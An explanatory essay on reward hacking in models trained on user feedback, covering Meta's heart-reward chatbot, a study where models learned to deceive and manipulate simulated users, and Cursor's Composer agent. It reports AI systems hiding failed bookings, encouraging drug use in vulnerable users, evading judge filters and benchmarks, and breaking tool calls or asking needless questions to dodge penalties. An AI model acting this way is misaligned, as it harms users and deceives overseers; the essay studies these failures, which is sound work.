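Suppose adding a farewell lowers a reply's helpfulness score by 0.2 and raises its heart score by 0.6. If w is the weight on the heart score, the total changes by −0.14 + 0.6w, which is −0.08 when w is 0.1 and +0.04 when w is 0.3. Only the aggressive model, which uses the 0.3 weight, would learn to add the farewell. But if the user's message was too unclear for any reply to help much, the farewell might lower helpfulness by only 0.05, and adding it would raise the total at either weight. Reducing the weight therefore removes only the hacks that lower helpfulness a lot.

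### What happened in the live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests on fixed prompts.

| Measure | Baseline (0) | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Messages with "bye" per 100,000 | 720 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
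| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate model and 28% with the aggressive one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

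Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in the Bradley–Terry model. By that formula, a gap of 0.25 in helpfulness scores means that the aggressive model's reply has about a 44% predicted chance of being preferred to the baseline's.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

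### How the model learned to say goodbye

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation that went well. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Most of the extra hearts probably came because the user was happy and leaving, which also led to the farewell. But a reward model trained to predict hearts scores farewells higher whatever the cause, and the chatbot learned to produce them even when nobody was leaving.

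In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive model says goodbye every time. Han and colleagues found this repetition most often when the user's message was hard to understand or gave no clear instruction.

Per 100,000 messages, the aggressive model received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and sent about 2,080 more messages with "bye". The farewells can't explain much of the gain, because even if each was still twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, 2,080 of them would get only about two more hearts than the same number of average messages. Most of the other 26 probably came from the warmer tone, which some users may have preferred.

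Shorter conversations could also have raised Meta's measure, hearts per message, without making anyone happier. If the chatbot's farewells cut a conversation from ten messages to eight, and the user still leaves one heart, the rate rises by 25%. Han and colleagues don't report hearts per conversation or per user, so it's unclear how much of the 28% this explains.

The reward model stayed fairly accurate. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one, not far above the actual increases in hearts. Predicting hearts more accurately would not have solved the problem, because part of the problem was that users give hearts for reasons other than the quality of the reply.

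### Refusals and false answers

Users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, even when it is right to refuse. The reward model therefore sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward. With that reward weighted at 0.3, safety violations still rose by more than one percentage point in both models, though it may have limited the increase.

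The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, but someone who asks a question often can't tell whether the answer is right. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward was probably useful only for improving tone and style. They recommend checking factual accuracy separately before releasing a model, but they don't report a measure of it for the three models.

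### Two ways to limit the hack

Han and colleagues dealt with the hacking by trying several reward weights and choosing one that didn't produce obvious hacking. They favoured the moderate model, which didn't say goodbye over and over but still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Its increase in farewells was about 60% of the aggressive model's, while its increase in hearts was only about a third of the aggressive model's. The lower weight made the hack less conspicuous, but someone still had to read the conversations to find it, and Han and colleagues say that this kind of inspection doesn't scale and misses subtler changes.

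They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell would then earn the heart reward when the user was leaving, but not in response to a greeting. This should prevent clearly unhelpful farewells better than lowering the weight on hearts, because hearts could no longer make up for a low helpfulness score. They didn't test it, and it depends on the helpfulness model recognising unhelpful replies. If that model gives a pleasant but false answer a high score, the heart reward will still favour that answer. Someone also has to choose the minimum helpfulness score, and the chatbot can still trade helpfulness for hearts as long as it stays above that minimum.

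### Meta's later work on engagement

A later Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting hearts, thumbs and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, but decided the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

One reason was that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, which was also the habit behind the "bye" hack. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated. A reward based on thumbs would therefore teach a model to ask fewer questions, which may help explain the drop in follow-up questions in the heart experiment. Because some kinds of conversation get far more positive reactions than others, a reward model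 can predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply.

Meta instead used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. It used the predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select examples for an earlier training stage. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in how much active users engaged.

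Training could still over-optimise for annotators' preferences. In version 12, the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new model's replies higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep the new model's win rate below 65%. This ceiling is a rule of thumb drawn from a handful of releases. It guards against a fall in engagement, so it wouldn't reveal a model that raised engagement in a way that was bad for users.

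Rewarding engagement can produce the opposite of the "bye" hack by teaching the chatbot to keep people in the conversation. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) found that training for longer conversations could make a chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, while training for positive reactions could reduce this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies that companion apps gave to goodbyes from simulated users. GPT wrote the users' earlier messages, and the researchers picked each farewell at random from a prepared list. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would be hurt, and others ignored the goodbye. The study didn't test whether a reward for engagement had caused these replies.

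## An experiment in which models learned to deceive the users who reward it

Rewarding Meta's chatbot for hearts taught it to say goodbye too often, which is irritating but does little harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rewarding a model for users' approval could also teach it to manipulate and deceive them. The researchers trained small open models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to encourage addictions and hide failed bookings. When only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users and treated the others well.

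The study appeared in November 2024, and its models are weak by today's standards. It is still useful because the researchers decided what each kind of user would reward, which a company with a live product can't do.

### The training loop

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, most of them a short message from a user with a problem or request. The agent, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied. Another model took the user's point of view and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave each, so a 30% chance of a 7 and a 70% chance of an 8 counted as 7.7.

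To imitate thumbs ratings, they treated the top sixteenth of each round's conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They then updated the agent with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs ratings because it learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired answers. The updated agent held a fresh batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

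Because the researchers picked the best sixteenth of each batch, some replies in every round earned a thumbs-up, however good or bad the batch was. A mildly flattering reply might rank at the top in the first round but be only average by the fifth, when a more extreme reply would take its place.

### Four kinds of conversation

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned to do |
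|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a problem such as gambling, theft or drug use, and wants support for it | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, hotel, event ticket or restaurant table | Hide the failure of the booking tool |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| Politics | Asks a loaded political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

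Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some of the advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained model called this a temporary loan and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

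The advice setting is the least realistic, because a simulated user who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial.

### The booking assistant

In one booking conversation, a simulated user that the researchers had told to dislike errors asks for three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The agent calls its search tool and gets an error because the database connection has failed. The user can see the agent's messages but not the tool call or the error. The agent writes a reply, and the user rates it.

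An honest report of the failure therefore tended to get a poor rating. The trained agent avoided this by claiming that the booking had succeeded or by asking for more details as if it had never called the tool. It also tried to talk users out of booking, and might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real customer would discover that a confirmation was false only on arriving at the theatre, long after rating the conversation. A customer who decided not to go might never find out that the tool had failed.

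The researchers made this deception easy to learn. In the agent's standing instructions, they told it that users could not see errors and would not know about one unless the agent mentioned it. The tool also failed every time, so no honest reply could lead to a booking. However, the instructions also told the agent not to give ticket details without a successful tool call, so a false confirmation broke a rule.

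The agent would still have an incentive to deceive customers if the tool usually worked. It receives the result of each call, so it can learn to report successes truthfully and hide failures, and the customer sees a confirmation either way. A booking company could catch false confirmations by comparing the agent's messages with the tool's log. That check would miss an agent that talks customers out of booking, because its messages don't contradict the log.

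### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is plausible for booking, where no customer can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups.

Susceptible users had background notes that described them as, for instance, gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. If such a user had a problem with overspending, the researchers told the simulated user to want encouragement to overspend. The other users had notes that suggested independence, and they wanted the chatbot to discourage overspending. The agent could read the notes, much as a chatbot with a memory can draw on earlier conversations, but it had to learn from the ratings what each group rewarded.

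Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It treated susceptible users about as badly as when they were far more common. The researchers gave a model trained with 10% susceptible users two descriptions of the same restaurant owner, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was exhausted at work. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him against relapsing and suggested exercise or meditation.

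Some invented ratings show why this policy earns more than treating everyone alike:

| Policy | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourage everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

If a share p of users is susceptible, and they rate encouragement g points higher than honest advice, a policy that recognises them perfectly and encourages only them earns an average of p × g points more per conversation than one that is honest with everyone. Here that is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 points. The gain shrinks as susceptible users become rarer, but it disappears only when there are none. Although the average hardly changes, the policy is trained on individual conversations, and in each one with a susceptible user the difference is the full five points.

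A real model would sometimes mistake one kind of user for the other. Let q be the probability that a particular user is susceptible, given what the model can see. Encouragement gains five points if the user is susceptible and loses six otherwise, so it pays when

5q > 6(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 55%. If only 2% of users are susceptible, a clue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise q that far. The background notes in the main experiment could provide such strong clues because the researchers had them written that way.

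Williams and colleagues also tried weaker clues about which users were susceptible, in a population where half were. When the model had no notes and the users' messages revealed little, it struggled to distinguish the two groups after one message but could do so over two turns. When both groups began with identical messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from these notes than from notes calling people gullible.

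The clue therefore doesn't have to sound like a weakness. But when half of all users are susceptible, q starts at 50%, so a slight hint is enough to give encouragement the higher expected reward. These tests don't show that a model could identify susceptible users from equally faint signs if they made up only 2% of all users.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share, just as a language model can discuss Paris even though little of its training text is about Paris. Real products collect fewer ratings per conversation than this simulation did. Meta AI's users, for example, left a heart on about one message in a thousand. At that rate, if 2% of messages came from susceptible users, a million messages would produce 20 hearts from them, and a billion would produce 20,000. So a very large product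 could collect enough examples for its model to learn this behaviour, even if a small one might never do so.

Real people may not fall into two fixed groups either. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with manipulative messages varied with the framing, such as an appeal to authority or a sense of urgency, and concluded that susceptibility is not necessarily a fixed trait. A model might then learn to recognise when a person is vulnerable, rather than which people are. Identifying vulnerable users in advance would be less effective against such a model.

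Personalisation makes the targeting easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each person wants, but it concedes that such a model could tailor its manipulation to one person's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate adapter. The model would no longer need to identify susceptible users, because each user's ratings would train only that user's adapter.

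### Safety data and a judge model

The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of preferred and rejected answers, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little.

The researchers also had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, look for and remove harmful conversations before the agent learned from them. The judge only selected the examples and did not supply the reward. The researchers tried giving it a short prompt, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

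In the booking setting, filtering stopped the agent from claiming false success, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead. Suppose an honest report of the error earns a rating of 3, discouraging the booking earns 6, and a false confirmation earns 9. Without a filter, false confirmations become the good examples. If the judge removes them, conversations in which the agent discouraged the booking have the highest remaining rating. Honest reports rank highest only if the judge catches every kind of deception that earns more than 3.

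The judge could see the tool calls that the simulated user could not, and its prompt gave hiding errors as an example of deception. It still missed the steering, because a question about the weather in New York doesn't look like a lie.

Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. The judge flagged most of the harmful conversations, and the ones it missed were much milder. But users still rated the slightly more encouraging replies among these higher. The agent learned to be more encouraging, and went well past the point where the judge would flag its replies. In the therapy setting, the judge was eventually rejecting almost every conversation. A developer who removes every clearly harmful example can therefore still train a harmful model, if users consistently prefer whichever remaining reply is closest to being harmful.

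The same judge could recognise most of the harmful therapy and politics replies, so it would have been more useful for blocking them before they reached the user. The rising rejection rate was also a warning, but it would be much harder to notice in a product where 2% of users are susceptible, because a perfect judge would reject only about 2% of conversations.

### Why standard tests missed the change

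Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Many of the scores barely changed, even when every user in training had rewarded harmful behaviour. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original model. The model trained to give harmful advice scored as less sycophantic than it had before training.

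One likely reason is that the test questions did not contain the clues that set off the behaviour. A sycophancy test might ask a factual question and add that the user believes a wrong answer, but it doesn't describe that user as dependent on the chatbot. In a comment under the blog post, the researchers guessed that adding such descriptions would make the scores much worse. A developer would still have to know which descriptions to add, and the favourite-colour experiment suggests the clue could be almost any detail that the training data happened to link with the ratings.

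Safety data made this problem worse because it improved the therapy model's test scores but left most of its harmful behaviour in place. A developer who relied on the scores would have thought the safety data had worked. The sycophancy tests OpenAI added after its GPT-4o update could also miss targeted behaviour, unless they include the kinds of user who reward it.

The researchers also asked a trained model to reason on a private scratchpad before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although they had never trained it on such reasoning. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness, but a monitor looking only for hostile plans would have missed most cases.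 The scratchpad may not show how the model reached its answers, particularly since the researchers pressed it hard to explain its motives.

### What simulated users can show

One objection is that the researchers simulated the users and chose settings in which deception would be rewarded. This objection is strongest in the therapy setting, where the researchers told the susceptible users to want encouragement, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could persuade a reluctant person. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to distinguish two groups of users and give each what it wants, even when what one group wants is harmful.

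Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. Their result requires only that a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, and they give several reasons to expect this. People like to have their views confirmed, they rate replies before the consequences arrive, and they can't see everything an agent does. Some may also reward bad behaviour on purpose. The first three reasons are hard to dispute, and the April 2025 update to ChatGPT showed that approval from real users can reward flattery. But I don't think this evidence supports the rates of harm in the simulation, where ratings were far more plentiful and consistent than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real users.

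Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. One of these platforms was Chai, whose experiments with conversation length and retention are described in the previous section. They say only that the training could have contributed, and a handful of cases is too few to separate its effect from other causes.

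Some developers instead treat direct user feedback as a protection against reward hacking. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a deployed recommendation system, argues that signals from users reflect their real preferences, whereas a reward model can be hacked. In live tests, training on user signals raised time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for training with a reward model. Dropping the reward model removes one source of error, but the agents in the simulation also learned from users' ratings without a separate reward model, and they exploited faults in those ratings.

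Researchers can test for manipulation on real people without first training a model to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. A developer could address the main weakness of the simulation by running such a test before and after a round of training on user feedback.

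### Evidence from human evaluators

Williams and colleagues cite one study with real people to support their results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on rewards that imitated human judgement. They then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of wrong answers about passages that they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

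This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the training. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. Carroll had earlier cited this evidence in the study with simulated users, which he co-led.

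Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The change of model therefore explains part of the difference from the original result. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The original study's first author defended the cut passages, saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either.

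The dispute is about paid evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues don't doubt that training on users' feedback can create an incentive to mislead. In their corrected experiment, the model improved most when it had the information to answer correctly and the scorer had the information to check, which suggests the incentive is weaker under those conditions. The booking assistant met neither condition, since its tool always failed and the customer couldn't see the error. Showing customers the result of each tool call would make a false confirmation much less likely to get a good rating. It wouldn't help the therapy users, who could read the whole reply and still rewarded it.

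## Cursor's coding agent, retrained every few hours on what users do

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, turns its users' ordinary behaviour into reward for those models. Programmers accept a suggestion or type past it, keep an edit or undo it, and move on to the next feature or complain. Cursor has retrained its models on this behaviour as often as every few hours. Its coding agent, Composer, learned two ways to exploit the process, both of which avoided penalties by leaving risky work undone.

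### Tab: when to show a suggestion

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion shown gets a label because the programmer either accepts it or passes over it, whereas Meta AI's users seldom left a heart.

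Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Tab should show nothing when even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next. GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, apparently used a separate filter for this in 2022. The filter scored each situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to learn when a suggestion was worth showing.

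Jain explains the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Tab therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor can move this threshold by changing the rewards. If the reward were 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection, the threshold would be 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

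The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30. The improvement came from removing suggestions that users didn't want, which was the purpose of the reward.

Even this simple signal depends on what developers count as a rejection. In *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the open-source project RLinf describes its imitation of Tab's training loop, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer still reading after 10 seconds therefore counts as rejecting the suggestion, which could teach a model to prefer code that people can read quickly.

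### Five hours from use to release

Composer is a much larger model than Tab, and is an agent that reads and edits files, searches the codebase and runs commands. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments, then continues training it on live use, a step the company calls "real-time RL". Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026.

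Cursor serves the current version of its model to users and collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their sessions. Software in the editor records what the users do, and Cursor converts those records into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights and tests the new version, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from sessions by Cursor's own engineers. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

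Cursor hasn't published the reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a response. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that, to evaluate changes to the software around its models, Cursor measures how much of the agent's code is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals and has a language model judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. Composer's reward may use similar measures, but Cursor doesn't say so.

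The cycle has to be fast because Cursor wants on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that it is training. The standard method of updating the weights depends on this. Let θ be the weights, π the model's policy and R(s, a) the reward for action a in situation s. The change to the weights that raises average reward fastest is the average of

∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)

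over the actions that the current model takes. This is the first section's rule of adjusting the weights in proportion to reward, written as a formula. After an update, the old sessions no longer show how the current model behaves, so averaging over them can push the weights the wrong way.

Jackson and colleagues give over-optimisation as one reason to avoid old data. Suppose Composer writes few comments in its code, and users keep its edits more often when it adds one. An update would make comments more common. If Cursor then trained on the same sessions ten more times, each update would make Composer add more comments, although no user had yet seen code with that many. Fresh sessions would show when users started deleting them.

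Even with fresh data, real use gives a noisy signal. A real request gets one attempt, compared with 16 or even 128 for a simulated task, so a poor result may be due to a hard task or an unclear request. Cursor therefore needs large batches, which Cassano says leave its chips idle for long periods. He adds that Composer has to be good before this training starts, because people won't use a bad agent and so won't give it feedback.

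Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests on live users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time taken to respond) | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the margins of error or the number of users. The first two measures are probably close to what the reward counts, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. Latency is more independent, though an agent can also respond faster by doing less.

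### Broken tool calls that disappeared from the data

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. If the chance of success is p, the average reward for an attempt is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 50%. At 30%, for example, it is −0.4. A broken call brings no penalty because Cursor throws the example away, so it is a better choice than attempting such a task.

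In this invented example, users give the agent 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones.

| | Attempts every task | Breaks the call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 120 | 90 |
| Examples left in the data | 200 | 100 |
| Average reward, broken calls discarded | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Average reward, broken calls scored −1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

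With the broken calls discarded, the average reward quadruples while users get 30 fewer tasks done.

An agent can learn a behaviour from data that never includes it. When valid attempts at hard tasks keep earning negative rewards, training makes those attempts less likely. The probabilities of all the agent's possible actions must add up to one, so other actions become more likely, including broken calls.

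A designer could have checked the reward formula and missed the fault, which was in the earlier step that decided which examples to score. The agent in Feng's example exploited a similar gap when its training software discarded attempts that ran out of time. Missing data also caused trouble at Meta, but there the users decided which replies got no reaction, whereas Composer's own actions determined which of its failures were left out of the data.

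Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. This works only if the penalty is large enough. If the penalty were only 0.2 in the example above, a broken call would still earn a better reward on average than an attempt with less than a 40% chance of success. A real attempt is always at least as good as a broken call when the penalty is 1, the same as for an ordinary failure.

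Tool calls can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Heule and Katz describe a system that labels errors by cause, such as invalid arguments, which are usually the model's mistake, or an outage at an outside provider. If training penalised both, the agent might learn to avoid a useful tool because it was sometimes offline. They don't say whether training uses these labels.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the broken calls. Cursor has alerts for unusual increases in tool errors, with a separate baseline for each tool and model, and these could catch this behavior.

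Cursor left fewer gaps of this kind in the simulated training of its next model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company penalised poor tool calls and kept attempts in the training data even if they ran past the maximum length. It kept them because discarding them had brought no benefit in small tests, but keeping them also stopped the agent from escaping a penalty by running too long.

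### Clarifying questions that replaced edits

Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made. A reply that only asked a question couldn't lose reward for bad code, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the reward function never began to discourage questions. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

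Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. As with the broken calls, asking scores higher on average whenever the edit's chance of success is below 50%. The agent would still make edits that were likely to succeed, so this reward alone would not make editing collapse. But if the reward penalised bad edits and gave nothing for good ones, even an edit with a 90% chance of success would average −0.1, and asking would always be better. Cursor hasn't said what the quirk was, so a reward that only penalises is just one possible explanation.

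Tab also earns zero for doing nothing, but in its case Cursor intended the result. Zero is about right when Tab makes no suggestion, because the programmer just carries on typing. It is too high when Composer responds to a request for a bug fix with an unnecessary question, because the programmer has lost time and still has the bug.

The reward for a question should depend on whether the answer helps. Suppose a good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1, and asking first subtracts 0.1 from that reward for the user's lost time. If a request is ambiguous, the answer might raise the chance of a good edit from 40% to 80%. The expected reward is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for asking first, compared with −0.2 for editing at once. If the request is clear but difficult, the answer might raise the chance only to 42%. Asking first then has an expected reward of −0.26, so the agent does better to edit at once. A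 reward of zero for every question treats these two cases alike.

Cursor discovered this hack through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but hasn't published the change. A simple penalty for questions could instead make the agent edit code when the user only wanted an explanation. For Composer 2, Cursor separately tested how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it avoids editing when it should only answer a question.

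The same behaviour could also have distorted Cursor's A/B results. Suppose users make 80 routine requests, where they keep 90% of the edits, and 20 difficult ones, where they keep half. They keep 82 of the 100 edits. If the agent responds to every difficult request with a question instead of an edit, they keep 72 of 80. The share of edits that stay in the codebase rises from 82% to 90%, although the agent has produced ten fewer useful edits. Dissatisfied follow-ups might also fall, because a user who answers a question isn't necessarily complaining. Jackson and colleagues don't say how often each version in the A/B test made an edit, or whether the test came before or after the fix.

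### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training, because the agent can exploit any part of the system that collects feedback and turns it into reward. But they argue that it is harder to get away with. They say each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users who are trying to finish their work will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

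This is true of faults that users notice quickly. If the agent's code crashes, the user will probably undo the edit or paste the error message into the chat, and Cursor can count either as a bad result. Live training also avoids a problem Cassano describes in simulations, where a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and behave differently than it would in production.

But neither of Composer's hacks shows users' objections correcting the agent. Both behaviours spread because they protected the agent's reward, as a hack does in a simulation. Users may well have found the extra questions annoying, but the reward evidently didn't reflect this enough to stop the agent asking them. The incentive changed only after Cursor noticed the pattern and rewrote the reward. A hack can therefore serve as a bug report only if someone is measuring something that reveals it.

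Developers can also do that kind of monitoring in simulation, where hacks don't affect customers. In some of the artificial tasks used to train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from a codebase and told the model to rebuild them. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Automated monitoring tools found both hacks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

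Jackson and colleagues also point out, correctly, that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what they want.

Frequent updates can also hide a gradual change, as in the earlier example of sycophancy growing in small steps. If Cursor released a checkpoint every five hours and each made 1% fewer edits than the last, editing would fall by about 29% in a week. Cursor needs to compare new versions with much older ones to catch this.

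Users are even less likely to expose a defect that they can't see. Suppose a quick way of writing some code satisfies the user 95% of the time, and a more careful way 90% of the time because it takes longer. With a reward of +1 for satisfaction and −1 otherwise, the quick method averages 0.9 and the careful one 0.8. But suppose 10% of the quick edits contain a security flaw that someone discovers months later, compared with 1% of the careful ones. If each flaw subtracts 5 points, the quick method's average falls to 0.4 and the careful one's to 0.75, so training on the first hour's feedback would favour the worse method.

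People also keep code they know is flawed. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued that some users accept a suggestion because editing it would be more work. Training would then favour code that is just good enough not to be worth fixing. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but the signal is ambiguous, since users may keep an edit because the code is right or because they are busy.

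Another commenter suggested following code into production to see whether it survives review, whether it is still running two months later and how many incidents it causes. Cursor partly does this by measuring how much code remains after fixed intervals. But code can also remain because nobody has looked at it again, and the companies with the best records of production failures may be unwilling to share them for training.

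Waiting for better evidence also conflicts with the need for on-policy data. If Cursor waited a week to see whether an edit survived, it could have released more than 30 newer checkpoints by then. Cursor could still use the result to evaluate Composer or detect a bad trend, but the result would be much less suitable for updating the current model.

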